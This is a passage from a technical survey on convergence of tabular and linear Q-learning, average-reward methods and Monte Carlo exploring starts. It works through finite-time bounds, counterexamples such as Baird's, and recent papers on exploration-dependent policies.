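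None of these results gives a convergence rate. Under a fixed behaviour policy, the learner's path is a Markov chain with fixed transition probabilities, and many rate proofs treat the state-action pairs visited after one mixing time as draws from the chain's long-run frequencies. When the policy follows the estimates, the transition probabilities change at every step and depend on the same random outcomes that must be averaged out in the proof.

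Earlier analyses avoided the problem by assuming that all policies mix at a common speed and visit every state with at least a common positive frequency. Nanda and Chen use a two-state example to show how easily this assumption fails. In the first state, one action keeps the learner there with a reward of 1, and the other sends it to the second state, from which both actions lead back. A learner that leaves the first state with probability p spends a share p/(1+p) of its steps in the second. This share is positive for every positive p but can be arbitrarily small. Some papers make the assumption only for the policies that the algorithm produces. Nanda and Chen call that circular, because checking the assumption requires knowing how the algorithm behaves, which the assumption is supposed to establish.

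Their own theorem assumes only that the environment is communicating. The learner uses the mixture of uniform and softmax exploration from Section 4, with temperature τ and a constant step size. If D is the largest error in the starting table, they prove that after k steps the mean square of the largest error is at most

$$3D^2\,(1-c_1\alpha)^k + \text{floor}.$$

The floor is roughly proportional to α when α is small, and the decay constant is

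$$c_1 = \tfrac12\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{|A|}\right)^{r}\mu\,\delta\,(1-\gamma).$$

The error shrinks linearly down to a noise floor. The constants μ, r and δ come from a reference policy, which the learner never has to follow. It can be any policy that connects all the states and gives every action a positive probability.

- ε/|A| is the smallest probability that the learner can give to any action.
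- μ is the long-run frequency of the state that the reference policy visits least.
- r and δ describe how fast the reference policy gets around. Within r steps, a slowed-down version of it, which stays put half of the time, gets from any state to any other with probability at least δ.
- 1−γ comes from the contraction of the Bellman operator.

The exponent is r because the learner may need to take r exploratory actions in a row to follow the reference policy's route, much as in Rokhlin's bound.

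The exponent should be r + 1. The lemma behind the theorem bounds the share of the rarest state-action pair, which includes an extra factor of ε/|A| for choosing the pair's action once its state is reached. The two-state example shows that this factor is necessary. There r is 1, but the rarest pair is staying in state A, which takes one exploratory action to reach A and another to stay, so its share is proportional to ε².

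The bound is very loose. In the five-state row with ε = 0.1 and the uniform policy as reference, r is 4, μ is 1/31 and δ is 1/256. With α = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and the corrected exponent, the bound on the typical error halves every 7 trillion steps. The simple factor in Section 5 gave a halving time of 230 million steps for a fixed policy that favours "left". The number of steps needed for accuracy ξ grows like 1/ξ², as it does for fixed policies. But the published bound also grows like (|A|/ε)^(4r+2), so halving ε in this example multiplies it by 2¹⁸, or about 260,000.

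The proof uses the Poisson equation instead of mixing. For a given table and policy, a pair's *excess* is the update made there minus the average update under the policy's long-run frequencies. The Poisson equation assigns each pair a total whose expected drop over one step equals the excess. When we add up the excesses along the path, successive totals cancel, leaving only mean-zero random noise and the changes in the totals caused by changes in the table and policy. The proof uses the slowed-down chain because the original one may be periodic and never mix.

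The changes in the totals are small only if the policy changes slowly, as it does with the softmax rule. From one step to the next, the probabilities in any state change by at most 2αH/τ in total, and this bound goes to zero with the step size.

### What exploration costs the learner

Nanda and Chen also bound how good the learner's behaviour is. If Q^{π_k} is the value of the policy that the learner follows at step k, then

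$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Q^{\pi_k}-Q^*\|_\infty^2 \le 12\gamma^2H^2\,\mathbb{E}\,\|Q_k-Q^*\|_\infty^2 + 12\,\varepsilon^2H^4 + 3\,\tau^2\nu^2H^2,$$

where ν is the logarithm of the number of actions for the usual softmax rule. The first term comes from errors in the table and shrinks faster when the learner explores more. The other two come from exploration itself and remain even when the table is exact. A small ε therefore gives slow learning and good final behaviour, and a large ε the reverse.

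Their experiments use a ring of 20 states with ten actions each. Nine actions leave the learner where it is and give a reward of 0, and the tenth moves it to the next state and gives a reward of 1. With γ = 0.99, moving is worth 100 and staying 99, but the initial table ranks them in the wrong order, with 90 for moving and 100 for staying. A learner with ε = 0.1 and τ = 0.1 reached Q\*, but more slowly than one that chose actions uniformly at random, and its error varied more from run to run. At the start, the softmax rule practically never chooses to move, so this learner moves on 1% of its steps, compared with 10% for the uniform learner. A trip round the ring then takes it about 2,000 steps instead of 200.

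The second experiment tracked the value of the learner's own behaviour for ε = 0.01, 0.05, 0.08 and 0.1. Smaller values of ε gave slower progress but better final behaviour, consistent with the bound. We calculate that once the table is right, the learner stays put needlessly on about 0.9ε of its steps, which lowers the value by about 8.9 out of 100 for ε = 0.1 and about 0.9 for ε = 0.01.

The corresponding term in the bound allows a loss of 3,464 for ε = 0.1 and 346 for ε = 0.01, so it is uninformative here. The factor H² covers environments where a single exploratory mistake, such as falling into a pit, can lose the learner nearly all the reward it could still earn. In the ring, a mistake loses one reward of 1.

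They also tried τ = 0, which their theorems exclude. The learner still converged with ε = 0.1, which makes exploration exactly epsilon-greedy, but not with ε = 0. The ring is a single environment where only the choice of actions is random, so these runs do not test how the noise floor depends on ε.

### Why exact epsilon-greedy exploration is harder

The theorems exclude τ = 0 because the bound 2αH/τ on the policy's movement then becomes infinite. Under exact epsilon-greedy exploration with two actions and ε = 0.1, an update that raises one action's estimate just above the other's changes that action's probability from 0.05 to 0.95, however small the step size. The long-run visit frequencies also jump, by a factor of 30,000 for the rarest state-action pair in the five-state row. These jumps may never stop if two actions are equally good.

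These jumps break only the step of the proof that requires the policy to change slowly. They do not threaten convergence, because every behaviour policy that visits all state-action pairs with positive frequency has the same target, Q\*. In October 2025 Nanda and Chen wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had published a finite-time analysis of Q-learning with exact epsilon-greedy exploration. The closest later results either smooth the policy, hold it fixed for a while or give no convergence rate.

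Singh, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *Regret and Sample Complexity of Online Q-Learning via Concentration of Stochastic Approximation*, study policies that change smoothly with the estimates and explore less as the total number of steps grows. They bound the *regret*, which sums the gap between the optimal value and the learner's expected future reward at each step, scaled by 1−γ to make each term comparable to a single reward. For a mixture of uniform and softmax exploration, the regret after N steps grows no faster than about N^(9/10), with high probability. The bound on the average loss per step therefore falls roughly like N^(−1/10), and halving it takes about a thousand times as many steps. Methods that add a bonus for rarely tried actions achieve regret that grows like √N.

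They say that the softmax part is there for technical reasons and that the learner remains effectively epsilon-greedy. The second claim is doubtful at ordinary run lengths. The theorem needs a temperature that falls more slowly than n^(−0.05), so it is still above 0.5 after a million steps. At a temperature of 0.5, an action that is worse by 0.1 has 82% of the best action's softmax probability. The uniform part is also large, with ε still between 0.25 and 0.5.

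For pure Boltzmann exploration with a temperature of 1/(b ln n), the bound contains a term N^(1−bΔ/2), where Δ is the smallest gap between the best action and a worse one in any state. With rewards between 0 and 1, the theorem requires b to be at most 1/(8H), and Δ is at most H, so this exponent is never below 15/16 and is close to 1 when the gap is small. The result also requires that the rarest pair's share shrink no faster than the probability of a single action. This condition fits environments where every policy visits every state often. In the five-state row, reaching the last pair takes five exploratory actions in succession while "left" looks best, so that pair's share can shrink like the fifth power of the probability of a single exploratory action.

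In *Mixing Regularization for Average-Reward Q-Learning and Q-Planning* (Roger, Qian and colleagues, 2026), the learner follows one policy until it has collected a fixed number of transitions from every state-action pair, and only then updates the table and computes a new policy. Because the policy is fixed within each of these epochs, abrupt policy changes between epochs do no harm. The paper gives finite-time bounds for a single trajectory with average rewards. However, the learner is penalized for departing from a given reference policy, and the bounds measure the distance to the solution of this modified problem, which differs from Q\*.

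*Convergence Guarantees for Federated SARSA with Local Training and Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) studies several SARSA learners that pool their results, and also a single learner that updates its policy only between blocks of steps. The number of steps the single learner needs grows like 1/ξ², up to logarithms, but it converges to SARSA's own fixed point. Nanda and Chen note a similar limitation in earlier finite-time analyses of SARSA, which require the policy to respond only weakly to changes in the table. SARSA reaches Q\* only if the policy can come arbitrarily close to greedy.

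Chang and Bansal use exact epsilon-greedy exploration with a fixed ε for the undiscounted problem of reaching a target. They prove that the estimates converge with probability one, but give no convergence rate.

A sharp rate for exact epsilon-greedy exploration thus appears to be open as of December 2026. A crude one follows from the arguments in Sections 2, 4 and 5, because they never use long-run averages. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, the table starts between 0 and H, and α is constant. For each pair, keep the running noise total W from Section 2. Given the past, the noise in each target has mean zero, however the learner chose its action. By the Azuma-Hoeffding inequality, a standard bound for such sums, there is then a 95% chance that none of the d totals exceeds H√(α ln(40dT)/2) in size during the first T steps. If none does, the counting of rounds in Section 5 goes through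 with one extra term, and after R complete rounds

$$\|Q-Q^*\|_\infty \;\le\; H\,\big(1-\alpha(1-\gamma)\big)^{R} + H^2\sqrt{\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\ln(40\,dT)}.$$

By Rokhlin's inequality, the learner has a fixed positive chance of visiting any given pair within the next n + 1 steps, whatever values the table contains. Here n is the number from Section 4. The number of rounds therefore grows in proportion to time, and the error shrinks linearly to a noise floor, even if the greedy action keeps changing.

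If a round takes about L steps, reaching accuracy ξ takes on the order of L·H⁵/ξ² steps, up to logarithmic factors. At worst, L grows like (|A|/ε)^(n+1). In the five-state row that is the sixth power, compared with the eighteenth in Nanda and Chen's published bound. The estimate is still pessimistic because it assumes every round runs at the worst possible speed. In the row, rounds become thousands of times faster once the learner discovers that "right" is better, and no published theorem for exact epsilon-greedy exploration accounts for that speedup.

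## Where is visiting every pair often enough still not sufficient?

The proof that tabular Q-learning converges with discounting relies on three properties besides repeated visits. First, an update changes only the entry for the pair just visited, which is not true of learners that share parameters between pairs. Second, discounting makes the Bellman operator shrink the largest error, a property that learners maximising average reward lack. Third, the target comes from that operator whatever policy the learner is following, which is not true of learners that use the total reward of whole episodes. Each of these kinds of learner can visit every pair with positive frequency and still diverge or settle on a wrong answer.

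### When one update moves several estimates

Large environments have too many state-action pairs for a table. A common replacement is *linear function approximation*, which describes each pair by a list of numbers, its features x(s,a), and estimates its value as a weighted sum of them, w·x(s,a). The learner adjusts the weights:

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,\big[\text{target} - w\cdot x(s,a)\big]\,x(s,a).$$

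An update at one pair therefore also moves the estimates of all pairs that share features with it.

Learning can diverge with only two states and one weight. Suppose the estimates are w for the first state and 2w for the second, all rewards are 0, both states lead to the second, and γ = 0.9. The true values are 0, which w = 0 gives exactly. If w = 1, the first state has an estimate of 1 and a target of 1.8, so an update there raises w by 0.8α. The second state has an estimate of 2 and a target of 1.8, and because its feature is 2, an update there lowers w by 0.4α. If the learner updates both states equally often, w grows without limit. The same happens for every γ above 5/6.

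Leemon Baird's 1995 counterexample shows that the updates can diverge even without the limitation of the single weight, which cannot represent most pairs of values. In the version in Sutton and Barto's textbook, there are six outer states and a central one, and all rewards are 0. The policy to be evaluated always goes to the central state and stays there. The estimate for outer state i is 2wᵢ + w₈, and the estimate for the central state is w₇ + 2w₈. With eight weights for seven states, the learner can represent any set of values. The states share only the weight w₈.

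Take γ = 0.99, α = 0.01 and the textbook's starting weights, which are 10 for w₇ and 1 for the rest. The outer estimates are then 3 and the central one is 12. In the first sweep, which updates each state once from the same starting weights:

- Each outer state has a target of 0.99 × 12 = 11.88, which is 8.88 too high for its estimate. It raises its own weight by 0.18 and w₈ by 0.089.
- The central state also has a target of 11.88, which is 0.12 below its estimate. It lowers w₇ by 0.0012 and w₈ by 0.0024.

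The six outer updates together raise w₈ by 0.53, and the central state's own update barely reduces it. The central estimate therefore rises from 12 to 13.06, even though its own update was downward. This raises the target for the outer states in the next sweep. The central estimate is about 295 after 100 sweeps and over a billion after 1,000. If the values were stored in a table, no estimate could have exceeded 12.

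A smaller step size only delays the growth. If every state is updated equally often, the estimates diverge for every γ above 15/17, or about 0.88. For γ = 0.99 and a small step size, they converge only if the central state is updated more than about 38 times as often as each outer state.

### Why the policy's own frequencies are safe

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that TD evaluation with linear features converges with probability one if the learner follows the policy it evaluates. They assume that the policy connects all the states, the features are linearly independent, and the step sizes satisfy the Robbins-Monro conditions and never increase.

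The proof replaces the largest error with an average that weights each state by its long-run frequency d(s):

$$\|V\|_d^2 = \sum_s d(s)\,V(s)^2.$$

Let PV be the table whose entry for s is the average value of V at the next state after s. The square of an average is at most the average of the squares. Under the policy's own frequencies, each state is the next state exactly as often as it is the current one, so ‖PV‖_d ≤ ‖V‖_d.

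Now suppose that all rewards are 0, so that the correct estimate is 0 everywhere. The average update changes the squared length of w, to first order in α, by 2α times

$$\sum_s d(s)\,V(s)\,\big[\gamma (PV)(s)-V(s)\big] \;\le\; -(1-\gamma)\,\|V\|_d^2.$$

So the weights shrink on average or, with non-zero rewards, their distance from the solution does. If the learner samples states with other frequencies, the inequality can fail. In the example with w and 2w, sampling the two states equally often makes the left-hand side +0.2w².

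Tsitsiklis and Van Roy also prove a converse. For any sampling frequencies fixed in advance over two or more states, and a discount factor close enough to 1, the weight diverges for some environment and a single feature.

In Baird's example, following the policy leaves the estimates for the outer states uncorrected, because the policy never returns to them. The convergence guarantee is also weaker than for a table. The weighted error in the limit is at most 1/√(1−γ²) times the smallest error the features allow, a factor of about 7 for γ = 0.99. Since the weights are visiting frequencies, the bound only loosely limits the error in rarely visited states. In the five-state row of Section 4, where "left" is the greedy action, a weighted error of 0.1 is compatible with an error of 41 in the last state.

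### When the weights also choose the visits

When values are stored in a table, visiting frequencies affect only the speed of discounted learning, but when states share weights, they also affect which values are learned. For example, if γ = 0 and two states with rewards 0 and 1 share a single weight, that weight converges to the fraction of visits made to the state with reward 1. If the learner also chooses its actions from its estimates, the estimates affect the visiting frequencies and therefore the limit, and there may be no limit consistent with the behaviour it produces.

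Suppose there is one state, γ = 0, and two actions. Action a gives a reward of 1 and action b gives −1. The learner estimates their values as w and 2w, so a has the higher estimate exactly when w is negative. If the learner chooses by a coin toss, w converges to −0.2 and the greedy action is a, the correct choice.

Epsilon-greedy exploration with ε = 0.1 does worse, even though each action always has a probability of at least 5%. While a is greedy, most updates come from a's reward of 1, and w moves toward 0.74. Once w is positive, b becomes greedy, most updates come from b's reward of −1, and w moves toward −0.48. With shrinking step sizes, w converges to 0 and the greedy action keeps switching. The learner takes b on a third of all steps and earns 0.33 per step on average, compared with 0.9 if a had stayed greedy. Q-learning and SARSA make identical updates here because γ = 0.

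*Gradient Descent for General Reinforcement Learning* notes counterexamples in which value-based methods diverge or oscillate between the best and worst possible policies. In 2022, Aditya Gopalan and Gugan Thoppe studied exact epsilon-greedy switching with linear features. They described the limiting behaviour with a differential inclusion, which allows a range of directions where the greedy action changes, as at w = 0 above. They assumed that each sample is drawn independently from the long-run frequencies of the current policy, which is not true of a real run.

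For Q-learning on a single run, the best general results concern boundedness. Sean Meyn proved in 2024 that the weights of linear Q-learning eventually stay below a fixed bound if the learner explores in a particular way. *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2025) added a rate. With step sizes proportional to 1/t^ω, for ω between ½ and 1, the influence of the starting weights on the mean squared length of the weight vector w decays like e^(−c·t^(1−ω)) for some constant c, leaving a constant bound. Their result applies to the unmodified algorithm, whereas earlier analyses often projected the weights into a fixed region, penalized large weights or assumed a nearly optimal behaviour policy.

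The behaviour policy is the mixture of uniform and softmax exploration from Section 4, with a temperature of 1/κ. When the weight vector is longer than 1, κ is a constant κ₀ divided by the vector's length, so scaling up all the weights leaves the behaviour unchanged. The theorem requires that the chain under uniformly random actions connect all states and not be periodic, that ε be small enough, and that κ₀ be large enough. With small ε and large κ₀, the learner mostly takes the action that its target assumes, which brings its visits close to the frequencies that are safe for evaluating a fixed policy. For a table, by contrast, any fixed ε above zero is enough, and the same paper proves that tabular Q-learning with a similar policy converges to Q\* itself.

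A bound on the weights prevents runaway growth like Baird's, but the learner can still behave poorly. In the example with a and b, this policy with ε = 0.1 and κ₀ = 100 makes w settle near −0.0075, so the switching stops, but the learner still takes b on a third of its steps.

*Extensions of Robbins-Siegmund Theorem with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives further convergence results for this kind of policy. It conjectures that other smooth versions of greedy choice would also work if they keep the uniform exploration and the scaling by the length of the weight vector.

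*On the Convergence of SARSA with Linear Function Approximation* (2022) studies a version of SARSA that projects the weights back into a fixed region after each update. If the rewards are not too large, the weights converge to a smaller bounded region, however sharply the policy reacts to the estimates. The paper treats epsilon-greedy exploration as close to a policy that reacts extremely sharply. Bounds for neural networks need stronger assumptions. For example, *Beyond the Independence Assumption* (Halgryn, Meylahn and colleagues, 2026) assumes a fixed behaviour policy, data whose dependence fades exponentially with time, and a Bellman operator with a special structure.

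### When there is no discounting

A learner that maximises the average reward per step has a different Bellman equation:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) - r^* + \sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\max_{a'}Q(s',a'),$$

where r\* is the best achievable average reward. Adding the same constant to every entry gives another solution, so only the differences between entries matter. The usual measure of error is the *span*, which is half the gap between the largest and smallest errors in the table.

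The simplest learning rule for this problem is Q-learning with γ = 1. Its entries may all keep rising forever, which does no harm if they rise at the same speed. With a global clock, a pair visited with long-run frequency μ(s,a) moves on average at a speed proportional to

$$\mu(s,a)\Big[r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\Big].$$

The differences between entries stop changing when this quantity is the same number c for every pair. Dividing by μ(s,a) and rearranging gives

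$$Q(s,a) = \Big[r(s,a)-\frac{c}{\mu(s,a)}\Big]+\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\max_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

This is the Bellman equation of a different problem, in which each pair's reward is lower by c/μ(s,a). If all pairs are visited equally often, the reduction is r\* for every pair, so the solution is correct. Otherwise, when r\* is positive, the reduction is largest for the pairs visited least often.

For example, take one state with two actions that both lead back to it. Action a gives a reward of 1 and is taken on 10% of steps, and action b gives 0.5 and is taken on 90%. The larger altered reward has to be 0, so c = 0.45. The altered rewards are 1 − 0.45/0.1 = −3.5 for a and 0.5 − 0.45/0.9 = 0 for b. The learner ranks b above a by 3.5, when a should be ahead by 0.5. This happens even though both pairs have a positive frequency and the step sizes can satisfy the Robbins-Monro conditions for each.

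Local clocks remove the distortion. With a step size of α/n at a pair's nth visit, a rarely visited pair takes larger steps, which make up for its fewer visits (Section 6). After k steps, every entry therefore moves at a rate of α/k times its bracket, so the differences between entries settle only when all the brackets are equal, which is the correct equation.

Chen and Nanda (2025) prove the same two results in *From Set Convergence to Pointwise Convergence*. With a suitable global step size, the table converges in span to a solution of the wrong equation, and that equation shares no solutions with the right one unless all pairs are visited equally often. The derivation above shows one more exception, which their proposition omits. If r\* = 0, then c = 0 and no reward changes.

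With the local-clock step size α/(n+h), where the constant h keeps the steps below 1, they prove that the mean squared span error falls like 1/k, up to logarithms. This rate requires α to exceed 2/(1−β), where β is the factor by which the Bellman operator shrinks the span. With a smaller α, the bound falls only like k^(−α(1−β)/2). The number of steps needed for accuracy ξ is at most of order

$$\frac{d^3}{\mu_{\min}^2\,(1-\beta)^5\,\xi^2}$$

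for d pairs, again up to logarithms. They expect that the dependence on everything except ξ can be improved.

The theorem assumes a fixed behaviour policy and β below 1. For β to be below 1, it is enough that any two state-action pairs share a possible next state. The two-state example of Section 1 does not meet this condition, because staying in A and staying in B never lead to the same state. In that example, the operator does not shrink the span.

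*Relative value iteration* (RVI) Q-learning avoids the altered rewards differently, by subtracting a running estimate of r\* from each target. The entries then stop changing only when every bracket, with that estimate subtracted, is 0, a condition that does not depend on the frequencies. The learner still has to reach that point, which is why the average-reward method mentioned in Section 3 can diverge with a global clock. Kar, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *O(1/n) Convergence Rate for RVI Q-Learning*, prove a fast rate for this method without assuming a contraction, but they update every pair at every step, so unequal visiting does not arise.

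With discounting, unequal frequencies do not change the limit (Section 3), but they can mislead the learner for a long time if the horizon is long. For example, if the learner with actions a and b starts from zero and uses γ = 0.99 and a constant step size of 0.01, it wrongly ranks b first for about the first 24,000 steps. With γ = 0.999, the wrong ranking lasts about ten times as long.

### Monte Carlo control

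*Monte Carlo* methods use no estimates in their targets. *Monte Carlo exploring starts* begins each episode with a state-action pair, follows the current greedy policy until the episode ends, and moves the starting pair's entry towards the episode's total discounted reward. Sutton and Barto's textbook calls the convergence of this kind of method one of the most fundamental open theoretical questions in reinforcement learning.

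On average, the target equals Q^π, the value of the current greedy policy, rather than the optimal value. Since that policy depends only on which entries are largest, a tiny change in the table can change every target by a large amount. The target is therefore not a continuous function of the table, so it cannot be a contraction.

Suppose one state has two actions that lead back to it, "work", which gives a reward of 1, and "rest", which gives 0, with γ = 0.9. If "work" is greedy, starting with "work" returns 10 and starting with "rest" returns 9. If "rest" is greedy, the returns are 1 and 0. The learner starts 90% of its episodes with whichever action is not greedy, uses small global step sizes and begins with a table of zeros. When "work" is greedy, "rest" gets most of the updates, moves toward 9 and soon overtakes "work". When "rest" is greedy, "work" gets most of the updates and moves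 toward 1, so it overtakes "rest" in turn. Both entries settle at about 1.01, far below the correct 10 and 9, even though "work" begins 89% of the episodes in the long run and "rest" 11%.

The failure occurs because how episodes start depends on the estimates. If the learner always began 10% of its episodes with "work" and 90% with "rest", the two entries would rise together to about 8.9. From then on, the entry for "work" would stay higher, and the table would converge to the right values.

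*On the Convergence of Optimistic Policy Iteration* (Tsitsiklis, 2002) proves convergence for discounted problems when every state-action pair starts episodes equally often. The proof tracks an inequality instead of using a contraction. The inequality holds when a full Bellman sweep would not lower any entry in the table, and it implies that the greedy policy's values are at least as high as the table's. Moving all entries by the same fraction towards those values raises them and, ignoring noise, preserves the inequality, so the table rises until it reaches Q\*. If the inequality does not hold at first, each update shrinks the shortfall. *Errata, On the Convergence of Optimistic Policy Iteration* (Tsitsiklis, 2020) fixes a flaw in the last part of this argument.

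The argument from one table to the next fails if some entries move by larger fractions than others. Tsitsiklis showed that convergence still holds when starting probabilities are fixed but unequal, provided the step size is 1/n, where n counts the updates to that state. More frequent updates are then offset by smaller steps, as they are for average rewards. The paper left open the case where n counts updates to all states, and it cited a known counterexample for arbitrary starts that only guarantee every state appears infinitely often.

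Local clocks do not help when the starting probabilities keep changing with the table. *Exploring Starts Are Not Enough* (Oliviers and Vinnicombe, 2026) gives an example with three states in a ring and γ = 0.9. "Move" pays 1 and leads to the next state, "stay" pays 0, and each action ends the episode with probability 0.1. With probability 0.1 the learner starts from a uniformly random pair, so each of the six pairs has at least a 1 in 60 chance of being the start. Otherwise the start depends on the greedy policy, under a rule that steers the learner through a cycle of six policies, each with one or two "stay" actions. In each state, the greedy action is updated at least as often as the other.

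In 99.6% of runs, all six entries converged to about 1.615, although the correct values are about 5.26 for "move" and 4.26 for "stay". This happens because of the sample-average step size, which is 1/n at the nth update of a pair. While the policies cycle, "move" gets more updates than "stay", so its steps become smaller. Whenever noise takes the learner to the optimal policy, which moves in every state, it starts uniformly from all pairs. The entries for "stay" then catch up because their steps are larger, and the learner leaves the optimal policy again. A step size based on each pair's own update count compensates for past update frequencies, which here differ from the current ones.

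The remedy in the same paper is to divide a common step size α_k by the probability that the learner gives to the starting action, given the starting state. On average, all actions in a state then move by the same fraction η towards their values under the current policy π. Suppose that after such a move action a′ overtakes the greedy action a. Comparing the two new entries gives

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a')-Q^{\pi}(s,a)\;\ge\;\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}\,\big[Q(s,a)-Q(s,a')\big]\;\ge\;0.$$

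So a′ is at least as good as a under π, and by the policy improvement theorem the new greedy policy is at least as good as the old one. In the example with "work" and "rest", the corrected steps make "work" gain on "rest" whichever action is greedy, so the trap disappears.

Noise can still cause a switch to a worse policy. Oliviers and Vinnicombe prove that from any point there is at least a fixed positive chance that the next policy is better, and that an optimal policy then stays greedy forever. Since there are finitely many policies, this eventually happens with probability one. They assume that every pair keeps at least a fixed starting probability, that ties are broken at random, and that the step sizes α_k satisfy the Robbins-Monro conditions, never increase and do not drop too abruptly.

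The learner needs to know only how it chooses the first action, not how often it starts in each state. The companion paper, *Convergence of Monte Carlo Optimistic Policy Iteration* (Oliviers and Vinnicombe, 2026), proves the version without rescaling, in which the first action is uniformly random and the starting states have arbitrary frequencies. This relaxes the 2002 theorem's requirement that starts be equally frequent.

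These theorems cover only updates of the starting pair. *First-visit* methods also update every later pair in the episode, from its first occurrence, so the greedy policy determines which entries change. For these methods, Oliviers and Vinnicombe's evidence comes from simulations on a ring of 13 states. They ran 40,000 learners for a billion steps each, giving each "stay" entry an initial count of M updates, with M between 3,000 and 12,000. By their fitted formula, about 19% escaped the trap for M = 3,000 and 0.01% for M = 12,000. None of the trapped runs that they continued to a trillion steps escaped.

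No one has proved that such runs stay trapped forever. The starting rule also depends on the estimates and was designed to sustain the cycle, so the simulations do not show what happens to first-visit learning with a fixed starting distribution. Convergence has been proved in some special cases. Wang and Ross (2020), in *On the Convergence of the Monte Carlo Exploring Starts Algorithm*, prove it for environments where an optimal policy never returns to a state within an episode, such as Blackjack. Winnicki and Srikant (2023), in *On The Convergence Of Policy Iteration-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove it for a first-visit method that looks several steps ahead when it improves the policy.
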